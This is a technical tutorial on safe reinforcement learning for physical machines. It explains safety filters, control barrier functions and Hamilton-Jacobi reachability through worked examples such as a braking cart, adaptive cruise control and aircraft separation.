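# Control barrier functions, reachability analysis and shielding in safe reinforcement learning

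## How is a physical hazard written as a set of states, and what does a safety filter do?

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a machine can learn a task by trial and error without causing damage, during training or afterwards. One approach, from control engineering, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and puts a separate component between the learned controller and the motors. This component checks every action before the machine carries it out and replaces those that would lead to a failure. There are three families of methods for building such components. Control barrier functions limit how fast a machine may approach danger. Reachability analysis uses a model of the machine's motion to compute all the states from which it can still avoid danger. Shielding uses a simplified model with finitely many states and enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating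 what must always or never happen. All three methods need the hazard to be described as a set of states.

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state, i.e. the variables (such as position and speed) that suffice to predict how the machine and its surroundings will evolve under given actions. It then chooses an action, such as a motor torque, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions, is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. The agent typically starts without knowing the dynamics (how actions change the state), so it has to try actions to find out. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees for each kind of learned controller and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics.

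Subtracting a penalty from the reward after every crash discourages crashes without forbidding them, and a larger penalty only makes them rarer. If a crash loses 1,000 points and a faster style of driving earns one extra point per run, the faster style earns more on average as long as it adds fewer than one crash per thousand runs. An agent that learns only from experience also has to crash to discover the penalty, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

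A more careful version gives the agent a budget. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formalism for this, each violation has a cost c, and the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost, E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ b. Suppose a crash costs 1, ends the run, and the budget b is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred then satisfies the constraint perfectly. *Survey and Tutorial* authors in chemical engineering make the same point about overheating:

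 in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a process has a maximum temperature, and the budget keeps the average cost of exceeding it below a threshold over many runs while prohibiting no single excess. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such budgets still permit rare catastrophes, and they require a failure probability of exactly zero instead. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise separates budgets on the total from hard limits that must hold at every step.

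### Why "not yet crashed" differs from "safe"

A limit that must hold at every step is hard to enforce because a violation may become unavoidable well before it happens.

A cart on a straight track is heading for a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². The failure set is the set of states that the designers declare unacceptable, which here means every state with d below zero, where the cart has run into the wall. Stopping with the bumper just touching the wall, at d = 0, counts as a success. Designers usually encode a failure set with a margin function, whose value is negative exactly on the failures, and for the cart this function can be d itself.

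If the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, it has not yet crashed, but it doesn't have room to stop. Full braking at 5 m/s² from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, so the cart needs 10 m. Even if it brakes at once, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

The cart is safe exactly when d ≥ v²/10. The spare distance, m = d − v²/10, stays constant under full braking because d and v²/10 both shrink at the rate v. If m is zero or more, full braking therefore stops the cart a distance m from the wall. Weaker braking makes m fall, and no action makes it rise while the cart is rolling forward, so a cart with negative m cannot stop before the wall.

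*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that sets out a common theory for most of the methods in the field, gives the example of a drone that has not collided with an obstacle but is flying towards it too fast to avoid it. The review calls a set of states controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the machine inside it for ever, and defines a safe set as a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure. If every state in a set has an action that keeps the machine in the set for the next step, the machine can stay there for ever, so there is no need to check infinitely many future steps separately.

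Small safe sets are easy to find. For the cart, one such set is all states with v = 0 in front of the wall, with a policy of never moving. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that does nothing, and they describe prototype cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A larger safe set for the cart is d ≥ v²/5, which assumes that the cart never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² and so needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the cart, simple algebra shows that this set is d ≥ v²/10. There is no such simple formula for a walking robot, and much of the research in this field concerns what to use instead.

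### The perfect filter

A safety filter checks each proposed action at run time and changes it if it would lead out of the safe set. Hsu and colleagues define a perfect, or least restrictive, filter as one that keeps the next state inside the maximal safe set whatever action the policy proposes, and that leaves the action unchanged if it would already do so.

Suppose the cart's controller acts ten times a second and the policy proposes coasting at 10 m/s, a speed at which the cart needs 10 m to stop. At 12 m from the wall, coasting for one step would leave 11 m, so the filter allows it. At 10.5 m, coasting would leave only 9.5 m, so the filter substitutes full braking. This slows the cart to 9.5 m/s at about 9.5 m from the wall, where it needs only 9 m to stop. The filter has to check one step ahead because once the cart is at 9.5 m and still moving at 10 m/s, no action can prevent a collision.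 Designers must also make sure that the cart stays safe between checks.

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, simulated the same cart with a policy that never brakes. The cart started 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s, a speed from which it needs 3.6 m to stop. A filter based on the maximal safe set let the cart coast to the set's boundary, 3.6 m from the wall, and then braked at the full 5 m/s². A second filter, based on a control barrier function, started braking earlier and more gently.

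The perfect filter removes only actions that would make failure possible, so the best safe policy remains available. Designers can therefore leave safety entirely to the filter and design it without considering the task. Oh and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that learns behind such a filter can still perform as well as the best safe policy. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest, so real filters use a smaller safe set and reject some harmless actions, a defect known as conservatism.

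### Fallback, monitor and intervention

Filters that look quite different on paper share a structure, which Hsu and colleagues break into three parts:

- a fallback (or backup policy), such as full braking, which can keep the machine safe from the states where the filter relies on it;
- a monitor, which determines whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action;
- a rule for intervening, which decides what the machine does when the monitor's answer is no.

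A monitor may evaluate a function that engineers computed in advance, such as d − v²/10 for the cart, or it may simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check whether the machine stops without a collision. The intervention may switch to the fallback or search for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Hsu and colleagues derive a general theorem from these parts. It requires the monitor to approve an action only if the fallback can keep the machine safe afterwards, under every disturbance the designers allowed for. It also requires the filter to output an action that passes the check whenever the fallback's own action passes. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in a state where the fallback passes will stay out of the failure set for ever, under any task policy. The proof is by induction. An approved action leads to a state from which the fallback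 still works, so at least one action will pass the check at the next step. The fallback therefore remains available throughout, even if the machine never uses it.

A safety filter also works when the hazard is partly unknown. For example, a robot may explore a building without a map, using sensors that reliably mark nearby space as free. The filter treats all unmarked space as wall and rejects any action after which the robot could no longer brake to a halt within the known free space. New observations can only enlarge that space, so a stopping plan that was safe remains safe. This holds only if the environment is static, because a person could otherwise walk into space already marked as free.

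How conservative the filter is depends on its fallback and how far ahead it plans. Hess and colleagues also tried a predictive filter on their cart. At every step, it searched for a plan that ended with the cart at rest in front of the wall. Each plan covered 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds, in which brakes of 5 m/s² can reduce the speed by at most 7.5 m/s. The filter therefore could not certify any speed above 7.5 m/s, even with the wall a kilometre away. The cart never went that fast in their test run, and the filter behaved much like the perfect one.

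### What kind of guarantee, and under which conditions

So far we have assumed that the cart follows its equations exactly. In practice, brakes vary, floors get wet, and some effects are missing from the model. Engineers represent these deviations with a disturbance term and then choose between two kinds of guarantee.

A worst-case (or robust) guarantee means that no failure occurs as long as the real machine's deviation from the dynamics model stays within an assumed limit, called the disturbance bound. If the cart's brakes might deliver as little as 4 m/s², the worst-case safe set shrinks from d ≥ v²/10 to d ≥ v²/8, and at 10 m/s the cart needs 12.5 m instead of 10. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and means that the machine stays out of the failure set for all time with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen by the designers. Some methods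 limit the failure probability of each step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee. If every step has an independent failure chance of one in a thousand, a controller that acts ten times a second has a 63% chance of failing within 100 seconds.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where occasional failures may be acceptable, but are more doubtful about them for cars. Many dangerous events on the road are improbable because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment can overlook them. If the allowed failure probability δ is above zero, a failure can happen even when every modelling assumption holds. A worst-case guarantee rules out such failures, but it depends entirely on the assumed bound on disturbances, and a large bound makes the machine overly cautious.

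better in every setting, and the choice depends on the stakes and on what the designers know about the disturbances.

The automated-driving industry calls the stated set of conditions under which a system must work safely its operational design domain. These conditions might specify certain roads, weather, times of day or, in an example from Hess and colleagues, crosswinds up to a given speed. Hsu and colleagues use the concept to answer the complaint that seeking formal guarantees means pursuing an impossible "absolute safety". A guarantee rules out a particular class of failures in a particular system under particular conditions. For the cart, those conditions would include a straight track, a wall that stays put, accurate sensors and brakes that deliver at least the assumed force. The machine has no guarantee outside its domain, and the safety standards for road vehicles therefore call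 for the system to detect when it is about to leave the domain and to carry out a controlled manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

### Trusting a small part instead of a large one

A neural network with millions of parameters is hard to inspect, and its safety is hard to establish by testing alone. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that an automated car would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to demonstrate acceptable safety. If a filter checks the network's actions, engineers have to assure only the filter, and they can retrain the network without repeating the safety argument.

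The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade industrial control software while the plant is running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the code had halted production. The usual protection, several computers that vote on each output, does not help with upgrades, because an improvement on a minority of the computers has no effect and a bug on the majority brings the system down. Simplex instead pairs the new software with a trusted safety controller and monitors the plant's state. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve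 damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In one demonstration the software balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could insert any bugs they chose into the application code. According to the report, their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

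In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while a secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had understood for decades. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. This range is in effect a safe set, with the secondary controller as the fallback. Sha also required that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly whatever the rest of the system does. A filter that shares a processor with a neural network and misses its deadline offers no protection, even if its mathematics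 is sound.

Hess and colleagues connect this tradition to current industrial standards on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in such systems, highlights monitoring and intervention at run time, which closely describes a safety filter. The standards calculate risk by multiplying four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, the probability that it produces a critical event, the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and the probability that severe harm follows. A filter would in theory reduce the third factor to zero, but Hess and colleagues concede that in practice it can only lower it, because the sets and the disturbance bound are estimated from imperfect sensors and models.

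The hardest preparatory work also remains outside the filter. People have to identify the hazards, define the operational design domain and show that the list of hazards is good enough. The filter then enforces what they specified. Assuring the trusted part can also be hard. For a machine with many state variables and an uncertain model, proving that a safe set is invariant can take about as much effort as validating the controller it was meant to guard.

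## How does a control barrier function limit an agent's actions?

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, with a limit on how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero. Because the agent's action affects how fast h changes, this limit restricts which actions the agent can take. A computer can check the restriction at every step without simulating the future. The resulting filter intervenes more gradually than the perfect filter for the cart, which does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can.

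The idea grew out of a 1942 result by Mitio Nagumo, who worked out when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. His condition applies only on the boundary of the set, where h = 0, and requires that h not be falling at any point there. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024) gives his German paper in English. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, functions which prove that a system with a fixed controller never gets from its starting states to an unsafe one. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended these in 2007 to systems whose actions can still be chosen, but they did not allow h to fall anywhere in the safe set. The present version, which lets h fall at a limited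 rate, dates from a 2014 conference paper by Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops it in full.

### The condition and why it works

The method assumes dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. The term f(x) is the rate of change when no action is taken, and g(x) describes how strongly each motor command affects each state variable. The action enters linearly, so doubling a force doubles its effect. Many vehicles and robots driven by forces and torques fit this form.

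Let u be the cart's acceleration towards the wall in m/s², so braking is negative, and suppose u can take any value from −5 to 5. The distance d changes at the rate −v, and the speed v changes at the rate u.

As the machine moves, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu), where the gradient ∇h lists how strongly h responds to each state variable. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, at least one action within the actuators' limits satisfies

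∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant with units of 1/s. The condition becomes ḣ ≥ −γh, so h may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

When α(h) = γh, the product e^(γt)·h changes at the rate e^(γt)·(ḣ + γh). The condition keeps this rate at zero or above, so the product never drops below its starting value. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), and a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. For other choices of α, one can compare h with the solution of ẏ = −α(y), which falls towards zero without crossing it. Nagumo's theorem gives the same conclusion, because α(h) is zero on the boundary and the condition there reduces to Nagumo's.

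The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the controller's output vary continuously with the state. The cart shows why continuity matters. When the cart is stationary with its bumper against the wall, h and ḣ are both zero whatever the action, so the condition by itself would allow the cart to accelerate into the wall. But the cart has to brake at 5 m/s² at every other point of the boundary, so a continuous controller can't switch to accelerating at this one.

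The older requirement that h never fall would make the cart almost useless. Its spare distance, h = d − v²/10, stays constant only under full braking, so a cart a kilometre from the wall would have to brake at full force as soon as it began to roll. Letting h fall at a limited rate removes this problem without excluding any safe set that the stricter rule allowed. Ames, Xu and colleagues proved that if some controller keeps a machine inside a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of h is never zero on the boundary, then h satisfies the relaxed condition for some α.

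### The nearest permitted action

At any given moment the state is known, so f, g, h and ∇h are just numbers and the condition is a linear inequality in u. It divides the possible actions into a permitted side and a forbidden side. The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² over u, subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

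This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Standard software solves small ones quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues mention walking-robot controllers that solved similar programs between 200 and 1,000 times a second.

If there is only one barrier and the actuators have no limits, the filtered action can be computed with a formula. The barrier condition on the action u has the form a·u + b ≥ 0, where a collects the terms that multiply u and b collects the rest. If the proposed action u_proposed satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds −(a·u_proposed + b)a/‖a‖², the smallest correction that makes the action satisfy the condition.

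*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, lists experiments with such filters on four-legged robots, an automated semitrailer truck, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen and a racing drone flying at 100 km/h. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an implementation on the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter jet. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) was an early paper combining barrier functions with reinforcement learning. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yun, Li and Azizan build the program into the policy network as its last layer.

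Choosing the nearest safe action at each instant does not always minimise interference overall. Wabersich and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its lower end by a motor. For six seconds, the proposed signal alternated between full torque in one direction and the other. An idealised filter given all the future proposals overrode them only during about the first 1.8 seconds, after which the pendulum could follow the signal without correction. A real filter does not have this information. Its step-by-step corrections can also leave a machine at rest short of its goal, a problem described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020).

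### The braking cart in numbers

For the cart, with h = d − v²/10, the rate of change is ḣ = −v − vu/5. Putting this into the condition with α(h) = γh and solving for u gives, for a cart moving towards the wall,

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

The filter outputs the lower of the proposed acceleration and this limit. Suppose the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. It needs 10 m to stop, so h = 2. With γ = 1 the limit is 5(0.2 − 1) = −4, so the cart must brake at 4 m/s² or more. With γ = 5 the limit is zero, so the cart may coast.

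| γ (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration at 12 m and 10 m/s | Distance at which a cart coasting at 10 m/s must start to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 m/s² | 20 m |
| 2 | −3 m/s² | 15 m |
| 5 | 0 m/s² | 12 m |
| 10 | 5 m/s² | 11 m |

The cart may coast as long as γh ≥ v, so its spare distance h would last at least 1/γ seconds at its current speed v. As γ grows, the filter approaches the perfect one, which lets the cart coast until it is 10 m away.

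A small γ makes braking gentler. With γ = 1, a cart that coasts in at 10 m/s starts braking at 20 m and never brakes harder than about 3.7 m/s². It then slows roughly in proportion to its remaining distance from the wall. This is why the barrier filter brakes earlier and more softly in the simulation by Hess and colleagues. The drawback for a learning agent is that the filter also forbids some safe actions, such as coasting at 12 m when γ = 1.

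When h = 0, the limit is −5 for every γ, so the filter requires full braking. Full braking also satisfies the condition everywhere else in the safe set, because it holds h constant. The function d − v²/10 is therefore a valid control barrier function for this cart.

Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the condition requires ḣ to be positive. Ames, Coogan and colleagues point out that the controller therefore drives the machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the set. This works only if the actuators have capacity in reserve. With γ = 1, v = 10 m/s and h = −1, the cart would have to brake at 5.5 m/s², which it cannot do. No choice of γ could help, because the cart is already outside its maximal safe set. The smaller safe set d ≥ v²/5 leaves some braking capacity in reserve. With h = d − v²/5, the limit becomes u ≤ 2.5(γh/v − 1), and the same values of γ, v and h require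 braking at only 2.75 m/s².

### Controllers that act in steps

The argument so far treats the action as something the filter can adjust continuously. A digital controller picks an action, holds it for a fraction of a second and then picks another. A reinforcement learning agent also acts in steps, so many filters use a discrete-time condition on the next state instead:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

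The filter lets the agent use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin in one step. After k steps, h is at least (1 − η)^k times its starting value, so it stays non-negative. With η = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe, which gives the perfect filter if h describes the maximal safe set.

For a cart at 12 m and 10 m/s that acts ten times a second, η = 0.1 requires braking at almost exactly 4 m/s², matching γ = 1, and η = 0.5 permits coasting, matching γ = 5. With η = 1, the cart could accelerate at nearly 4.8 m/s² for one step and still be able to stop afterwards.

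The discrete condition is usually harder to compute with. The action appears inside h, which for the cart produces a term in u², so finding the nearest permitted action is no longer a quadratic program. For a complicated machine, the search may be slow or stop at a poor answer. Wabersich and colleagues also note that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. A system that moves in jumps can cross a boundary without landing on it, so checking the condition only at the boundary does not prove that the system stays safe.

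Many engineers therefore keep the continuous condition and evaluate it at each step. This is sound if the steps are short enough, but it can go badly wrong if γ is large. If γ = 20 and the cart is 11 m from the wall, moving toward it at 10 m/s, then h = 1 and the condition permits full acceleration. After a tenth of a second of full acceleration, the cart is about 10 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and needs 11 m to stop, so it will crash even though it satisfied the condition when checked. Yun and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming smooth enough functions and a sufficiently fast control rate.

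### When the action drops out of the condition

The examples so far used a function that already contained the braking distance. A designer who simply wants to keep the cart off the wall might try the margin function itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, and the condition becomes

−v + γd ≥ 0.

The action no longer appears in the inequality, so the filter can only allow every action or none. At 12 m and 10 m/s with γ = 1, the inequality holds, and the filter allows every action, including full acceleration. At 8 m and the same speed, the inequality fails whatever the agent does, so the filter allows no action.

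This happens because a force changes the speed immediately but the position only later. The relative degree of a function is the number of times you have to differentiate it before the action appears. It is two for h = d, and one for h = d − v²/10 as long as the cart is moving. Limits on position have relative degree two on any machine driven by forces, so the problem arises in most robotics tasks. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) shows it for a car that must keep a fixed gap to the vehicle in front.

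High-order control barrier functions solve this by applying the same idea repeatedly. For the cart, the first step defines a second function from the left-hand side of the failed condition:

ψ = ḋ + γ₁d = γ₁d − v.

As long as ψ ≥ 0, the earlier proof shows that d stays non-negative. The new function contains the speed, so its derivative contains the action, and the filter can enforce ψ̇ + γ₂ψ ≥ 0. Written out, this is

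u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

The cart must start with both d and ψ non-negative, and the filter then keeps them non-negative. A limit of relative degree three needs one more such function, and each further degree adds another. Xiao and Belta allow a different α at each stage. If every α multiplies its argument by a constant, their method reduces to the earlier exponential control barrier functions, whose constants engineers can choose with standard techniques from linear control. Some definitions require that the action's coefficient never be zero at the last stage, and *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) relaxes this requirement.

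Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe using exponential barriers for a two-legged robot walking across stepping stones. The foot has to be on the stone only at the end of each step, but a barrier has to hold at every moment. The designers therefore required the swinging foot to stay inside one circle and outside another, which guides it onto the stone. Both limits depend on the foot's position, so they have relative degree two. In simulation, the robot crossed stones with varying gaps and both barrier functions stayed non-negative.

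The choice of α matters even more when there are several such functions. Xiao and Belta simulated a car that started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car travelling at 13.89 m/s, with a minimum gap of 10 m. A version with a square-root function restricted the car from the start and, at one setting, kept it from reaching its desired speed. A version with quadratic functions began restricting the car later, yet after 20 seconds the gap was still about 13 m above the minimum, while under the linear version it was within a millimetre of it. The comparison shows how much the result depends on tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the function's shape, because the constants also differed between versions.

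### When the actuators are too weak

A function can meet the relative-degree requirement and still be invalid, because the condition may require more force than the machine can produce. For example, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, the cart's high-order filter would require it to brake at 8 m/s² when it is at 12 m and moving at 10 m/s. Its brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though the cart could stop in time, within 10 m.

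With the constants reduced to γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5 and a speed limit of 10 m/s, full braking satisfies the condition at every state where d and ψ are non-negative. But the safe set is now v ≤ d/2, so the cart may travel at 10 m/s only when it is at least 20 m away, which is twice its stopping distance. At 2 m/s it must stay at least 4 m away, although it could stop in 0.4 m. Xiao and Belta likewise shrink their functions α until the required braking is within the car's limits. They found suitable values by simulating from one starting state, which does not show that the values work from others.

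Ames, Xu and colleagues met the same difficulty with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed unless a slower car is ahead. They required a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel and used h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v is the speed of the following car. The speed appears in h, so the relative degree is one. In their simulation the car always kept the required gap, but its acceleration and braking exceeded the comfort limit of a quarter of gravity because they designed the filter without a limit on force.

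They fixed this by including the braking distance in the function. They assumed that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the following car responds at once with its own maximum permitted braking. The new h is the current gap minus the gap needed to keep to the 1.8-second rule throughout this worst case. With it, the car began braking earlier and met both the gap and the force limits. The calculation had to distinguish several cases, depending on which car can brake harder and which stops first, even though it covered only two cars on a straight road with no reaction delay.

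They also designed a barrier for lane keeping with the same form as the cart's. For a car drifting towards the edge of its lane, h is the distance to the edge minus the sideways stopping distance, ẏ²/(2a_max), where ẏ is the sideways speed and a_max is the largest permitted sideways acceleration. With a_max = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is ẏ²/10, matching the cart's v²/10. Both designs worked because the designers could calculate the shortest stopping distance by hand.

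A barrier that is valid for one machine may be invalid for a slightly weaker one. If wet brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the function d − v²/10 still requires 5 m/s² at its boundary, so the cart has no permitted action there.

### Finding a valid function

Once a valid h is available, the proof is short and the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Most of the work is finding h and showing that every state in its safe set has a permitted action within the actuator limits. Testing sample states is not enough, because a single state without a permitted action breaks the guarantee.

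For simple machines, engineers guess a shape for the safe set and check it with algebra. Wabersich and colleagues chose an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular speed for their pendulum. The resulting filter corrected the torque smoothly, without the rapid switching they saw in a filter that intervened only at the boundary. But the ellipse covered notably less of the safe region than a set they computed by reachability analysis. The safety value function from reachability analysis can also serve as a barrier.

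If the dynamics are polynomials, software can do part of the search. It looks for a polynomial h such that certain expressions can be written as sums of squares, which proves that they are never negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain that the main obstacle is that some of the unknown polynomials multiply each other, so the program has to hold some fixed while it solves for the rest, and then swap. Researchers have used this method to find barriers for combined lane keeping and cruise control. The resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

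Ames, Xu and colleagues left open how to construct barriers under actuator limits for general systems, and Wabersich and colleagues still listed this as an open question in their later tutorial. Yun and colleagues wrote in 2026 that finding and verifying such barriers scales poorly with the number of state variables. They build the barrier from a backup policy instead of writing down h explicitly.

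## How does reachability analysis find the largest safe set?

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from the dynamics model and the failure set, so nobody has to guess its shape. Working backwards from failure, it finds the states from which the machine cannot avoid failing within one step, then within two, and so on until a further step adds no new states. The remaining states form the maximal safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also assigns each state the smallest safety margin that the best policy will meet from there onwards.

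### A game against the worst disturbance

The method comes from the theory of pursuit. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, studied games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. Hsu and colleagues explain that Isaacs replaced the question of whether the pursuer catches the evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets if both sides play as well as possible. An evader who always maximises that closest distance will escape whenever escape is possible.

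In a safety problem, the controller takes the evader's part and the disturbance takes the pursuer's. At each step the controller chooses an action u. The disturbance w then takes whichever value within its bound does the most harm, and the machine moves to the next state f(x, u, w). The score of a run is the lowest value that the margin function g reaches along the way. (The letter g now stands for the margin, not for the effect of the motors.) The safety value function V(x) is the score from state x when both sides play perfectly, and it satisfies

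V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The equation holds because the lowest margin of a run occurs either now or later. If g is the distance to a wall in metres, V = 4 means the best controller can always stay at least 4 m away. A negative V means the disturbance can force a collision.

The disturbance is chosen second and can depend on the current action but not on later ones. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) adopted this order in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* so that any error would make the unsafe region too large rather than too small. They also note that letting the disturbance change at every instant can be far too pessimistic for an uncertain quantity that stays constant throughout a run, such as the mass of a load.

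### Why V ≥ 0 marks the maximal safe set

The computation of V starts with V₀ = g and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, V_k(x) is the lowest margin that the best controller will meet within the next k steps. The values never rise from one round to the next, because adding steps to a run cannot raise its lowest margin. Once a round changes no values, the result satisfies the equation and the computation is finished.

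Every state with V ≥ 0 is safe. Its margin is non-negative, and by the equation, some action leads to a state where V is at least as high under any disturbance. The same holds at that next state, so the machine can keep its margin non-negative forever.

Every safe set S lies entirely within the states where V ≥ 0. S contains no failures, so V₀ is non-negative throughout it. From each state in S, some action keeps the machine in S, so if V_k is non-negative throughout S, then V_{k+1} is too. By induction, this holds after every round, so V ≥ 0 throughout S.

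The argument for safety also applies at any higher level of V, so the states where V is at least a small positive number ε also form a controlled-invariant set. Wabersich and colleagues keep the machine in this set to protect against numerical error.

### A small grid by hand

A cart is d cells from a wall and moves v cells toward it each step. Before each move, the controller may raise v by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, as long as v stays between 0 and 4. There is no disturbance yet, and the margin is again the distance to the wall, g = d.

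The state d = 5, v = 4 starts with a value of 5, its current distance. Braking takes the cart to d = 2 at speed 3, and holding the speed takes it to d = 1 at speed 4. Braking is better, so the first round lowers the value to 2. The same round lowers the value of the state d = 2, v = 3 to 0, and the second round lowers it to −1. The value of the original state therefore falls to 0 in the second round and −1 in the third, where it stays. A cart that starts in this state will end up one cell inside the wall even if it brakes at every step.

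The table gives the smallest distance that the calculation has not yet ruled out at each speed.

| Round | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A cart at speed 4 that brakes at every step moves three cells, then two, then one, and then stops. Each round includes one more of these moves, so the limit rises from 3 to 5 to 6 and stays there. The final value at this speed is V = d − 6.

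Suppose the floor is slippery and every move may carry the cart one cell too far. In the worst case it slips each time, moving four, three and two cells, so the smallest safe distance at speed 4 grows from 6 to 9 cells.

### Continuous time and two aircraft

If the time steps shrink towards zero, the equation becomes

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x), max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w) },

where f now gives the state's rate of change. At every state, either the lowest margin is the present one, so that V = g, or the best action against the worst disturbance holds V constant. The cart with continuous brakes from the earlier examples shows both cases. Its spare distance d − v²/10 is its safety value function while it rolls towards the wall, and full braking holds that distance constant. At rest, V equals the distance d.

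Mitchell and his co-authors proved that an equation of this type, with the remaining time as an extra variable, describes exactly the states from which the opponent can force a failure within that time. If only the final position counted, a vehicle could pass through an obstacle before time ran out and still count as safe. Their proof therefore lets the opponent freeze the motion at any moment.

They applied the method to two aircraft, one of them treated as a pursuer, that fly at fixed speeds and can turn at a limited rate. The aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart. The state needs only three variables, two for relative position and one for relative heading. A computer stores V at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. For identical aircraft, game theory gives the exact boundary of the unsafe region, and the computed boundary was off by less than 3% of a grid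 cell on average and by about one cell at worst. The computed region can be too large or too small, so the method needs a buffer such as ε.

Mitchell and colleagues also report a test on about 1,600 examples using traffic data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. A grid works well for three variables, but its size grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits the method to about six.

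### A filter that acts only at the boundary

Once V is available, the perfect filter accepts a proposed action if V will be non-negative at the next state under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that maximizes the worst-case value of V at the next state.

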